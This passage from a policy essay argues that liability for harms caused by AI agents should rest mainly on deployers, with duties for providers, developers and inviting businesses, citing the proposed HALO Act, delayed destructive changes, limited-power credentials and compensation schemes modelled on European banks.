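The deployer makes the decisions that matter most to an action-based rule. It chooses the tools, issues the credentials, sets the limits and decides how long its clerks have for each payment. It also gets most of the benefit. The HALO Act, a proposed American rule for autonomous weapons, likewise places the duty on the organisation that uses the system. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that the act would give a human commander the final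 say over any course of action and require detailed records of how the military chose its targets. The objection to relying on deployers is that many are small firms that understand AI much less well than the Pentagon does.

A system's owner can stop a harmful action on it whatever model sent the action, including a modified open-weight model that no developer controls. Railway's undo period for deletions is one example. But expecting every website to defend itself against agents it never invited would be unfair, and some would respond by blocking all agents, including useful ones. A more reasonable duty would cover only banks, cloud companies and other businesses that invite software to connect. They could be required to offer credentials with limited powers and to delay destructive changes before they take effect.

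The main duty should fall on the deployer, because the deployer's choices largely determine the tier. Providers should have to supply the controls and information that deployers need, and developers should remain responsible for testing their models, especially for dangers that do not depend on tools.

If duties are divided this way, each party could blame another after an accident, and the person harmed might be unable to prove who was at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what developers, providers and deployers know, and that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve this "many hands" problem. The deployer could partly address it by compensating the victim first and then seeking to recover the money from its suppliers, much as European banks do with unauthorised payments. Small deployers would probably need insurance to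 afford this, and insurers would want to know what the agent can access before setting a price.
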